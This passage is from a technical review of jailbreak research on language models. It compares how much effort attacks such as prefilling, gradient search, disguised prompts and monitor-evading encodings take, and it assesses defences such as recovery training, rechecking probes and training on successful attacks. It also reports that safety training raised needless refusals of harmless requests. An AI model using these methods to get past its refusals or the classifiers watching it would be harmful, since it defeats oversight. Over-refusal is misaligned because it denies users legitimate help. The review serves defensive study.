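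Among the trained Tulu 3 versions, the supervised one was the hardest to break with every attack, and later training made the model easier to break. Static disguises needed only half as much computing to succeed on half of the requests against the final version as against the supervised one. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that the final stage's rewards gave refusals too little weight, but they didn't test either explanation.

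Later training stages don't always weaken refusals. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, who also started from Llama-3.1-8B, found that a preference-trained version was far safer than a supervised one. What a stage teaches probably matters more than when it comes. The supervised Tulu model may also resist attacks partly because it refuses too much in general, which can't be detected by attacking it with harmful requests.

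One weakness of this study is its judge, a compressed 8-billion-parameter model that compared each response with the rewritten prompt instead of the original request. In one of the paper's examples, adaptive refinement began with a request about evading detection while pirating files. By the tenth attempt the prompt had drifted into a question about sharing open-source software, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success. A more helpful model will answer more of these drifted prompts, so the rise from 42% to 79% may partly measure helpfulness. The other two attacks keep the original request in the prompt and also did better against the later stages, so the upward trend is probably real.

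The results also depend on the limit of ten attempts, so "never" in the table means only "not within ten attempts". If adaptive refinement had kept breaking the supervised Tulu model at its average rate, it would have passed 50% on the thirteenth attempt. It would probably have taken longer, because the chance that the next attempt succeeds usually falls after repeated failures, but a few more attempts could still have changed the measured effort from infinite to modest. Ten steps is also very few for a gradient attack, which may run for hundreds.

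Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B raised the effort needed for static disguises by about 16% and for adaptive refinement by about 43%, but the gradient attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the training used attacks written in natural language, whereas gradient attacks produce token strings unlike anything a person would write. If this difference explains the results, the training taught the model to resist one family of prompts without making its refusals harder to overcome in general.

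The ranking of the two Qwen models under adaptive refinement also reversed as the attack used more computing. At first the attack succeeded on fewer requests against the ordinary model, but with more computing it succeeded on fewer against the safety-trained one. The safety training would therefore have seemed harmful if researchers had measured only early successes, and clearly beneficial if they had measured only the final rate.

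An attacker who is free to choose will use the working attack that takes the least effort, so a model's work factor is the lowest figure in its row. By that standard, the extra safety training on Qwen3-4B achieved very little, since static disguises remained the easiest attack and took only slightly more effort than before. The gradient result hardly matters to such an attacker, but it is more useful as evidence about depth because it reveals a weakness that the easier attacks missed.

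The amount of computation an attack needs is also a flawed measure of refusal training because it rises with the size of the model. Between the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate rose 20-fold for the gradient attack and 2.8-fold for static disguises. The success rate of the static disguises fell only from 99% to 94%. Much of the 20-fold increase comes from running a larger model at every step. A gradient attacker can also avoid some of that computation by developing prompts on a small model and sending them to a larger one. Prompts developed on the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, a rate that soon levelled off however long the attack ran.

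### The price of a reusable jailbreak

Attackers can't calculate gradients on a company's hosted model, and they pay by the token to use it. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate an attacker's effort in dollars. Their tests for the nonprofit FAR.AI covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of these domains.

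*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 fixed attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500. The prices below are for random search, and those for the two models without a universal jailbreak are statistical lower bounds.

| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
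|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

An attack designed by the expert was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is another reason not to treat attempts as equal. But expertise mostly made attacks more effective against weaknesses that random search had already exposed. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93.

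The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't rule out fairly reliable jailbreaks. The team's automatic evaluators missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks identified by human labels. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the threshold. The team also left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, so the result is compatible with Franco's finding that tree search jailbroke Fable 5 on about 5% of requests.

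### Expert hours

Specialists at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) time how long they need to find a universal jailbreak in a deployed system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work there, Davies compares two models released six months apart. The earlier one took about 10 minutes and the later over seven hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025. The specialists broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the later model.

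Other comparisons in the talk show that this progress was uneven. One model resisted attacks for about five hours on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and one timing per model is very little data. If finding a jailbreak were a matter of luck, with the same chance of success in every minute, a 42-fold difference between two timings would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true difference anywhere from about 1.1-fold to 1,600-fold. The need for a new attack is better evidence than the exact ratio that the later model was harder to break. The specialists had probably also become more skilled between the tests, in which case the timings understate the improvement.

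These hours measure the time needed to discover a method, rather than the probability that a given request succeeds. Once attackers have the method, they can reuse it on many other requests with almost no extra effort. A published jailbreak can reduce the next attacker's time from hours to minutes even if the model stays the same. The 10-minute figure for the earlier model therefore depended on what other attackers had already made public.

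More recent results use other units. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of a break within one attempt on requests about chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and on requests about biological weapons at 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures give only the first point of a survival curve, and the best-of-N studies found that rankings at one attempt can reverse after many.

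The cost of a jailbreak also doesn't measure what the attacker gains from it. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easily people can deploy them. The proposal resembles the severity scores that security engineers give to software flaws.

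### Refusal training or the safeguards around it

A person attacking a hosted product faces system-level safeguards, such as classifiers and filters, as well as the model's refusals. AISI attributes the improvement in some systems to new safety training, additional real-time monitoring and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. The rise in attack time from 10 minutes to seven hours could come from any of these, so it can't show that refusal training became deeper.

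On a single model, attackers needed five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harms. AISI notes that companies may design a monitoring model to cover only one category of request. If that explains the difference, the shorter time is the better guide to the refusal training, because the attackers faced few other defenses. But the company may also have trained the model harder on biological requests, and AISI adds that harms with few legitimate uses are easier to defend against.

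Researchers can't tell from an attack's overall success rate how much protection comes from the model's refusal training and how much from a classifier that screens its responses. Suppose a model complies with 5% of attack prompts and the classifier misses 2% of the harmful responses. If the two kinds of failure are independent, 0.1% of attempts succeed, or one in 1,000. A model with no classifier that complied with 0.1% of prompts would have the same success rate, even though the first model's refusal training alone would fail after about 20 attempts.

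The failures may not be independent either, because some disguises work on both the model and the monitor. Other disguises only get past the monitor. AISI describes attackers who use a language or an encoding that a capable model understands but a weaker monitoring model doesn't, which doesn't make the capable model more willing to comply.

The cleanest way to separate the layers is for the same attackers to work on four versions of one system, with enough time on each:

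| Refusal training | Classifiers and filters | What the attack effort measures |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | The product as users meet it |
| Yes | Off | Refusal training |
| No | On | Classifiers and filters |
| No | Off | Whether the model can give the harmful help at all |

Usually only the developer can provide all four, but outside testers get some of this access. For AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers worked with the model's cyber classifiers turned off to observe what the model itself would attempt. The same arrangement would work for attacks on refusals, although that test concerned an agent acting without permission rather than a jailbreak. The attackers should start afresh on each version, or different teams should attack the versions in different orders, because a method found on one version will shorten the work on the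 next.

Ehghaghi and colleagues instead ran open-weight models on their own computers. No outside safeguards interfere in this design, provided that the attackers only write prompts and don't alter the model. But the results can't be compared with those from hosted products. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index, tests closed models through their developers' services and open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This fairly represents what a motivated attacker would face, but it means a closed model can score higher than an open one whose refusal training is just as good.

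An easier method is to record which layer stopped each attempt. This works well for classifiers that read the model's output, because the developer can keep the blocked response and have a judge assess it. But when a classifier that reads the input blocks a prompt, the model never receives it, so nobody learns whether the model would have refused. Survival analysis would treat such a prompt as censored, but the usual formulas assume that censored cases are no different from the rest, and input classifiers are designed to block the most suspicious prompts.

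### Whether persistent jailbreaks reveal the wrong goal

Davies recalls an early expectation that smarter models would understand a situation well enough to stop giving harmful help. Models have since become much smarter, but by the end of 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

A model has misgeneralised a goal if it behaved well in training because it was pursuing a different goal that happened to call for the same behaviour there. Applied to refusals, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

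1. Capable models can usually recognise harmful requests.
2. A model whose goal was to avoid helping with harm would refuse whenever it recognised harm.
3. Attackers keep getting harmful help from such models, despite years of further training.
4. Therefore training has given the models some other goal, such as refusing requests that resemble the harmful ones in the training data.

Timm and colleagues found evidence for the first premise when they asked the models they tested whether the requests were harmful. For almost every chemical and explosives request, every model answered yes. The conclusion would also explain why o3 refused a blunt question but answered it when it was phrased as an engineer would ask it, and why extra safety training helped Qwen3-4B against natural language attacks but not against gradient attacks.

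The best reply is that a model with the right goal would also keep failing if it made occasional mistakes, because attackers make so many attempts that even very rare mistakes would give them what they want. The best-of-N results look like such mistakes, because prompts that had worked once usually failed when Hughes and colleagues sent them again. A model with a settled alternative goal should treat the same prompt in much the same way each time. A model with the right goal can also be deceived. A doctor who prescribes a drug because a patient lied convincingly has the right goal but a false belief, and a model that recognises a plain request as harmful may not recognise it inside a story.

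Random mistakes can't explain universal jailbreaks, however. An attack that works on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain exploits a systematic gap, and 385 of the 500 expert attacks on Grok 4.5 met that standard. Such a gap may exist because the model learned habits of refusal that certain kinds of prompt don't trigger, rather than because it has a goal. The inserted-token experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation, because it made many models go back to refusing partway through a harmful answer. The models still had the disposition to refuse, but the harmful text hadn't triggered it.

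Asking the model within the disguised conversation whether the request is harmful would help decide between these explanations. If it said yes and still helped, a false belief that the request was harmless couldn't be the reason. Persistence alone supports the narrower conclusion that refusals don't cover all the forms a harmful request can take. In AISI's tests, even that conclusion applies to the whole system rather than the model alone, because the specialists also had to defeat the classifiers.

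### Capability and robustness

AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. More capable models resisted slightly better, but capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies concludes that the large gains came from companies' deliberate investment in defences.

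Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found a much stronger relationship by varying the attacker as well. They removed refusals from 22 open models, used them as attackers in over 600 pairings with 29 target models, and ran four automated attacks that imitate human methods. For each target, they took the highest success rate any attacker achieved within 25 attempts. This rate fell slowly as targets became more capable, then sharply once they surpassed the strongest attacker. With four exceptional models left out, capability accounted for 83% of the variation.

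The researchers measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They converted each share p to log(p / (1 − p)) and defined the capability gap δ as the attacker's value minus the target's. Their median curve across targets is

log(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = 1.73 · δ − 0.79.

When attacker and target are equally capable, δ is zero and the predicted success rate is about 31%. An attacker that scores 62% has a predicted success rate of about 9% against a target that scores 80%. If the scores are swapped, the predicted rate is about 68%.

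The two findings conflict less than they appear to. AISI's attackers were people, and Panfilov and colleagues' curve is fairly flat where the attacker is much stronger than the target, so differences between targets would matter little there. AISI also used attacks selected from the competition, which may have hidden some differences between models. Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers will lose their advantage as models surpass them, but this assumes that a knowledge test measures attacking skill well and that people won't invent better methods.

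The curve also affects how to interpret automated red-teaming results. Franco tested Anthropic's leading models with attacker models of about 30 billion parameters, which were presumably much less capable than their targets. Some of the resistance may therefore reflect the capability gap, and a stronger attacker could have succeeded more often, and perhaps sooner, against the same refusal training.

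The four exceptions were early Llama models, three from Llama 2 and one from Llama 3, and they resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety tuning. The Llama 2 models are known for refusing harmless requests, and the Llama 3 model seems to have been trained against attacks. Because these models have open weights, the result is better evidence than AISI's expert-hour figures that training can raise the effort an attack requires, even without classifiers.

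But one of the four is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, whose chat version Qi and colleagues used to demonstrate shallow alignment. So a refusal that depends mostly on the opening words of the response can still be hard for an attacker who can only write prompts to get past.

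## Training that extends refusal beyond the opening words

Token depth is how far into a response safety training has an effect. Comparing the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with other models can't show how much token depth contributes to attacker effort, because the models also differ in size, training data and much else.

Researchers can get stronger evidence by training a copy of a model to refuse later in its responses as well as at the start, changing as little else as possible, and attacking both versions in the same way. If the retrained copy takes more effort to break, then a lack of depth was part of the reason the original broke so easily. But extra safety training can also make a model more cautious in general, which would raise attacker effort even if depth had no effect.

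### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues ran this experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They collected 256 harmful requests that didn't overlap with their test sets. For each request, they generated a refusal from the model itself and a harmful answer from a jailbroken copy.

Each training example consists of the request, the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and then the whole refusal. Half the time k is zero, which makes an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100, so the refusal begins partway through the harmful answer.

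To keep the model useful, the researchers mixed in harmless requests with the original model's own answers. Training minimises

α · E[−log π(r | x, h≤k)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(y′ | x′)],

where x is a harmful request, h≤k is the first k tokens of its harmful answer, r is the refusal, x′ and y′ are a harmless request and its answer, and E is an average over examples. With α at 0.2, harmless examples have four times the weight of harmful ones. The first term scores only the tokens of the refusal and takes the harmful opening as given, so the model learns to abandon such openings without learning to write them.

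After this training, the model differed from the base version much more than before in the later tokens of harmful answers. Every attack the researchers tried also succeeded less often.

| Attack | Test set | ASR before | ASR after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% | 15-fold |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | HEx-PHI | 51.5% | 2.9% | 18-fold |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% | 13-fold |
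| Gradient attack | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% | 2-fold |
| Gradient attack | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% | 3.5-fold |
| Varied sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% | 5-fold |
| Varied sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% | 84-fold |

The training made the model slightly less useful. On a general test of answer quality, it beat an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

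Prefilling reproduces the situation in the training examples almost exactly, so the steep fall in its success rate shows mainly that the model learned what it was trained to do. The gradient attack, which searches for a string of tokens that makes the model likely to open with agreement, is a more demanding test, and its success rate fell least. Deeper refusals still cut that rate by half or more, so shallow alignment must have been part of the reason the attack worked. But the string stays in the prompt while the model writes the rest of the response, so it may keep weakening refusals after the opening. The model was also trained to recover from a compliant opening only on plainly worded requests, and that training may not carry over fully to prompts that look nothing like them.

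### Depth and the number of attempts

The test with varied sampling settings comes closest to repeated sampling. Qi and colleagues drew one response at each of many values of temperature and two similar settings, and kept the most harmful one. If they varied one setting at a time, they made 49 attempts per request, and the success rates are ASR@49.

On HEx-PHI, the share of requests for which all 49 attempts failed rose from 45.1% to 88.7%. To get back to the original success rate, an attacker would have to run the 49 attempts m times, where 0.887ᵐ = 0.451. That gives m ≈ 6.6, or about 325 attempts. This assumes that all requests are equally hard. In practice the easy ones would succeed first, so the attacker would need more than 325 attempts.

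The 10-token prefilling results suggest that a harmful opening became 18 times less likely to lead to a harmful answer. If nothing else had changed, the attacker would need about 18 times as many attempts, which is compatible with the figure of at least 6.6 times. On MaliciousInstruct, though, the same calculation gives more than 180 times. A success rate of 1% is too low for a precise estimate, but the model may also have become better at opening with a refusal, since half of its safety examples were ordinary refusals.

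Nobody appears to have published a test of a recovery-trained model with thousands of attempts per request, so it is unknown how deeper safety training affects the attack success rate after that many attempts.

### Separating depth from extra safety training

As a control, Lyu and colleagues trained two copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same harmful requests and refusals. One copy learned to refuse immediately, and the other after 50 tokens of a harmful answer. When the researchers prefilled 25 harmful tokens, the first copy gave harmful responses 75.3% of the time and the second 3.8%. Both copies had the same amount of safety training, so the difference must come from where the refusals began. This is strong evidence that token depth itself makes a model harder to attack, at least by prefilling.

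The protection was weaker in situations the training had not covered. With 100 prefilled tokens, the second copy's failure rate rose to 20.9%. When harmful text appeared partway through a refusal instead of at the start, the copy failed 18% to 34% of the time, depending on the length of the text. *SafeThinker* (2026) likewise reports that existing defences degrade rapidly under prefilling.

Lyu and colleagues then trained a third copy on refusals in which harmful text could appear anywhere. For each example, they tried 32 random positions for the text and used the one where the model was most likely to continue harmfully. The failure rate on harmful text in the middle of a response fell to between 2.7% and 5.9%, and prefilling succeeded about as often as it had against the second copy.

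This third copy also resisted attacks on the prompt better than the original model did. The gradient attack's success rate fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. The success rates of two adaptive attacks fell to 1.0% each, though they were already low against the original model, at 7.5% and 5.5% of 200 requests. The researchers didn't run these attacks on the copy with ordinary refusal training, so some of the improvement may come from extra safety training of any kind.

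*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) connects depth and prefilling less directly. It measures how much training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers by taking the logarithm of each token's probability in the unaligned model divided by its probability in the aligned model. A new training method raised the average at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. With natural logarithms, typical tokens went from being about 27 times less likely than in the unaligned model to about 8,000 times less likely. Prefilling also became less effective. But suppression rose at the opening too, so the result doesn't separate the effect of greater depth from that of stronger training overall.

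### Protecting only the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues also tried the converse, leaving the depth of refusals alone and protecting the opening during later fine-tuning. Their training rule multiplies the usual update for the token at position t by

wₜ = 2σ(βₜ · log(π_aligned(yₜ) / π(yₜ))),

where σ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1, π_aligned is the probability the original aligned model gives the token, and π is the probability the model gives it now. At the start the two are equal and the weight is 1. As fine-tuning makes the token more likely, the weight shrinks, and it shrinks faster when βₜ is large. The researchers set βₜ to 2 for the second to fifth tokens, where a tenfold rise in probability cuts the weight to about 2%. From the sixth token onwards βₜ was 0.1, and the same rise leaves the weight at 89%.

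This rule produced the earlier result in which fine-tuning on harmful examples led to an attack success rate of 4.6% instead of 88.9%. It also kept the rate low when the fine-tuning data trained the model to present itself as completely obedient (8.1% instead of 79.5%) or to comply only after a secret phrase (10.9% instead of 90.9%). Part of this protection came from starting training gradually. Without the gradual start, the success rate under the rule was 29.1% on harmful examples and 69.6% on the obedience data.

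Strong protection at every position was even safer, at 0.5% on harmful examples, but the model learned less from harmless data. It still improved at summarising conversations and writing database queries, but less than under the standard rule. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, it answered 2.1% correctly, compared with 37.4% when strong protection covered only the opening and 41.7% with none.

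Recovery training gave much less protection against deliberate fine-tuning. Attacks still succeeded 55.2% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on harmful examples. Recovery training did reduce accidental damage from fine-tuning on a harmless summarisation task, after which the model gave harmful responses to 2.1% of requests, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary model. Protecting the first tokens worked better than recovery training against an attacker who can fine-tune the model, but *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) describes deeper fine-tuning attacks that get past this protection.

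### Recovery training under adaptive attack

The 2024 experiments didn't include attackers who rewrite their prompts in response to the model's replies. Zhang and colleagues later tested recovery-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 against four attacks, using 50 AdvBench requests. They counted an attack as successful if the model didn't refuse.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B, original | Llama 2 7B, recovery-trained | Gemma 2 9B, original | Gemma 2 9B, recovery-trained |
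|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 72% | 34% | 56% | 18% |
| Automatically generated disguises | 58% | 2% | 92% | 94% |
| Adaptive refinement | 18% | 6% | 70% | 60% |
| Adaptive tree search | 40% | 6% | 88% | 78% |
| Average | 47% | 12% | 76.5% | 62.5% |

On Llama 2, recovery training made every attack much less successful. On Gemma 2, it helped against the gradient attack but hardly at all against the three that use natural language. With 50 requests, the rise from 92% to 94% is one request, and each 10-point fall is five. Most of this research uses Llama 2, which may make the method look more general than it is.

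Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to reasoning in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. To test how much the start of a chain of thought affects the answer, they gave four models the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning. The models' average safety score fell by 36.4%.

They then used such openings in reinforcement learning. The model continues from the flawed reasoning and is rewarded only for its final answer, so it has to depart from that reasoning to score well. The training updates exclude the supplied opening. This gives the model practice at recovering from flawed reasoning, which ordinary reinforcement learning does not provide.

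On two models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, safety on jailbreak prompts improved by an average of 21.0% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. Those tests used no prefilled reasoning, so what the models learned from flawed openings also helped against attacks on the prompt. Peng and colleagues also designed two attacks against their own method, one that replaces the whole chain of thought and one that repeatedly resets it, and report that the models stayed safe. Both attacks require control over the model's reasoning. They test recovery severely but don't show how the models would fare against a long adaptive search over prompts.

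Two other methods also train models to recover after going wrong. *AdvChain* (2025) trained models on examples of reasoning that goes wrong and then corrects itself, which lowered the success rate of an attack that diverts safe reasoning towards compliance. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) taught Llama-3-8B to discard what it had written and start again by producing a special marker. Unsafe responses fell from 6.1% to 1.5%, and the model became more resistant to four attacks, including one adaptive attack.

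### Rechecking safety during the response

Zhang and colleagues built a defence, Any-Depth Alignment, on their finding about the tokens that open a model's turn. It adds depth without retraining. In its simpler version, the system pauses at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and copies the response. It inserts the turn-opening tokens into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the model refuses, the system stops the response and shows the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original response.

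The other version uses a linear probe to read the hidden states at the inserted tokens, so the model doesn't have to write anything for the check. If the probe classifies the text as harmful, it stops the response. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

With 500 harmful tokens prefilled, the original Gemma 2 model refused at most 1.3% of requests in any of four test sets, while the recovery-trained version refused 47% to 61%. Periodic rechecking raised the refusal rate to between 79% and 94%, and the probe raised it to at least 99.7%.

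Rechecking also helps explain why recovery training did so little for Gemma 2. On the same 50 requests, rechecking cut the success rate of the automatically generated disguises from 92% to 6%, adaptive refinement from 70% to 26%, and tree search from 88% to 34%. A refusal partway through a response can evidently stop these attacks, but recovery training hadn't taught the model to refuse at that point when the request was disguised.

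Further fine-tuning can also quickly undo the depth that recovery training adds. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma 2 model's refusal rate with 100 harmful tokens prefilled fell from 90% to 10%. The probe still caught more than 99% of these prefill attacks after 1,000 steps. It was less reliable against attacks on the prompt. After 500 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the automatically generated disguises succeeded up to 50% of the time, compared with 2% before.

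The probe is a system-level safeguard, because it is a separate classifier that decides when to stop the model. Its low attack success rates are therefore little evidence of how deep the underlying refusal training goes. The probe also works only where the operator controls the software, since anyone running an open-weight model can switch it off. Even when it is running, some harmful text may reach the user before the next check. The tests used general-purpose attacks, and an attacker who designed prompts to mislead the probe might do better.

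### Making the early decision explicit

*ShallowDefend* argues that extending protection deeper into a response is not always better. If the first part of a response determines the rest, a developer can put the protection there instead. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply.

Reinforcement learning trains the decision on scripted conversations, half of them harmful and half harmless. In one version, the reward is 1 if the model's final decision matches the known type of conversation and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise, so no judge has to read the reply.

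Across five sets of multi-turn attacks, training raised the average share of safe responses from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Only asking the untrained models to use the format raised it to 66.3% and 71.8%. Conversations written by human attackers remained the hardest, with safe responses from the trained models at 58.5% for Llama and 75.2% for Qwen.

The decision itself seems to account for most of the safety gain. When the researchers removed it from the format but kept the assessment, the model was less safe against human-written attacks than the original model. When they forced untrained models to write "refuse", every reply was safe.

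When an attacker can only write prompts, making the opening refusal more reliable can raise the number of attempts needed as much as extending refusal deeper into the reply. But an attacker who can write the opening of the reply faces only the protection that comes after it. *ShallowDefend* tested this later protection by forcing a refusal decision and then prefilling part of a harmful reply. The trained Llama model's safety declined gradually as the prefilled text got longer, but the trained Qwen model did only slightly better than the version without this training.

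Even this method changed what came after the decision, not just the decision itself. When the researchers forced the decision to "comply", the trained models still gave far more safe replies than the untrained ones.

The results also don't show that an early decision works better than recovery training, because the comparison didn't include recovery training. The attackers followed fixed scripts and couldn't adapt, which the paper acknowledges as an open limitation. Its repeated-sampling test drew only 12 responses to each of 104 plainly worded requests. The trained models almost never switched to complying, but 1,248 samples are too few to rule out an average chance of about 0.2% per attempt, which would be enough to get compliance with many of the requests within 1,000 attempts each.

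### More refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses more of everything will be harder to attack, so gains in safety mean less if needless refusals rise with them. In *ShallowDefend*, needless refusals roughly doubled for Llama-3.1-8B, from 10.0% to 20.4% on one set of harmless requests that look dangerous and from 30.0% to 54.4% on another. For Qwen3-8B, they rose from 7.2% to 26.4% and from 15.6% to 56.8% on the same two sets. General knowledge and reasoning scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would not notice the increase in refusals.

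There is less evidence on recovery training. Qi and colleagues measured general answer quality, which may not reveal needless refusals of borderline requests. Zhang and colleagues write that recovery training substantially increases such refusals, and they observed this in Llama 2, but in Gemma 2 the rate on one standard test fell from 14.0% to 12.8%. Recovery training had also made Llama 2 much safer, while it had barely helped Gemma 2 against natural-language attacks. With only two models, this pattern could be chance, but part of Llama 2's improvement may have been general caution.

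To address this problem, Peng and colleagues also started the model's responses to some harmless requests with reasoning that leaned towards refusal, and rewarded the model for recovering and answering helpfully. Helpfulness on requests that tend to trigger needless refusals improved by 7.8% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, and safety also improved. General caution would have lowered helpfulness, so it can't explain the safety gains.

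## Training against the attacks that succeed first

If attacks tend to succeed early, a developer can collect the prompts that worked in the first step or two, train the model to refuse them, and repeat the process on the retrained model. This approach tries to stop particular prompts from producing a harmful opening, whereas recovery training teaches a model to turn back after one.

Developers already use similar cycles with attacks of all kinds. *ReSI* (2026) describes several, including MART, in which one model writes attacks and a target model learns safe responses to them, in alternating steps. *Safin-1.5* (2026) collects new attacks against each new version of a model, which also catches weaknesses that earlier rounds of training introduced.

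The reasons for concentrating on early successes are mostly practical. Prompts that work at once take the least effort to find, are the most likely to be used by ordinary people, and are often the most common in the records of an attack. Each one may also represent many similar prompts that would also work. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that during the first twelve rounds of an attacking model's training, attacks that resembled a recent success worked 13 to 14 percentage points more often than the rest.

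### Casual and persistent attackers

The uneven model from the discussion of repeated sampling gives harmful help 46% of the time on a fifth of requests and 1% of the time on the others. One attempt at each of 1,000 requests would produce about 100 successful attacks, 92 of them on the weakly protected fifth. Training on these early successes would therefore focus mostly on the requests where the model most needs it.

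Suppose the training works perfectly and lowers the 46% to 1%. The table compares this with an improvement that leaves the success rate on easy requests unchanged and cuts the rate on hard ones to a tenth.

| Attempts per request | ASR@N, original model | ASR@N, easy requests fixed | ASR@N, hard requests ten times harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 10 | 28% | 10% | 21% |
| 100 | 71% | 63% | 28% |

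Fixing the easy requests greatly hinders casual attackers, who give up after a try or two, but has little effect on persistent ones. The number of attempts needed to break half of the requests rises only from 47 to 69. Making the hard requests harder to break hinders persistent attackers much more than casual ones, but early successes provide little data for doing this, because only 8 of the 100 first-attempt successes come from hard requests.

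The averages in the table weight all requests equally. If the weakly protected fifth includes the most dangerous requests, fixing it could matter far more than those averages suggest, because an attacker seeking an answer to one of them would then need about 100 attempts on average instead of two.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) reports a similar split after one round of collecting attacks, fine-tuning on them and attacking again. The attack success rate fell by 17 to 83 percentage points against a Qwen model, depending on the setup. It fell by at most 3 points against a Llama model, but the attack needed two to four times as many queries.

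### Plain refusals and explanations

In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models on attacks collected in much this way. For each of 1,000 harmful requests, their attacking model had up to 20 turns to get DeepSeek-V3.2 to help, and it could choose from 17 kinds of disguise. It succeeded on 998 requests, 289 of them on the first turn. Successful attacks took 3.08 turns on average and 19 at most.

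Many attacks succeeded early, but the first turn wasn't unusually effective. The success rate was 29% on the first turn and averaged about 34% per turn afterwards among attacks still running, assuming that the two failed attacks used all 20 turns. Training only on first-turn successes would have discarded 71% of the successful attacks. Shen and colleagues used all of them and kept attacking the remaining two requests until those attacks succeeded too.

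For each successful prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote an explanation of the harmful aim, the trick that disguised it and the reasons to refuse, followed by a refusal. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller reasoning models on these examples. The table gives the average attack success rate on four benchmarks for their main model, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Prompts used in training | Responses used in training | Average ASR |
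|---|---|---|
| No extra training | No extra training | 66.7% |
| Successful jailbreaks | Plain refusals | 62.6% |
| Original harmful requests | Explanations and refusals | about 21% |
| Successful jailbreaks | Explanations and refusals | 6.7% |

Training on successful attacks paired with plain refusals, the closest match to the simple proposal, hardly helped. Most of the gain came from the explanations, possibly because a reasoning model can decide to comply before it starts its answer, and plain refusals don't train the reasoning. A rival method that trained the same model to produce a fixed sentence about not answering in its reasoning, and then refuse, reached 27.4%.

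The trained model also did well against other attacks. Single-line refinement, tree search and a gradient-based attack each succeeded on 1.25% of requests, down from between 30% and 43%. But the researchers reused prompts they had written against the original model, so the attacks were not adapted to the new refusals.

Their own attacking model is a harder test. With a limit of ten turns, its success rate fell from 72.8% to 18.0%, and the average number of turns rose from 4.86 to 9.08. If failed attacks count as ten turns, the average chance of success per turn fell from about 15% to 2%. Attacks therefore took much more effort, though this attacker used the same kinds of disguise as the training data.

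### Which attacks are worth training on

An attack that succeeds often isn't necessarily good training material. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure an attack's usefulness to the defender with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's gains among its members. Let v(S) be the safety score of a model whose defence uses the set of attacks S. With n attacks in total, the value of attack i is

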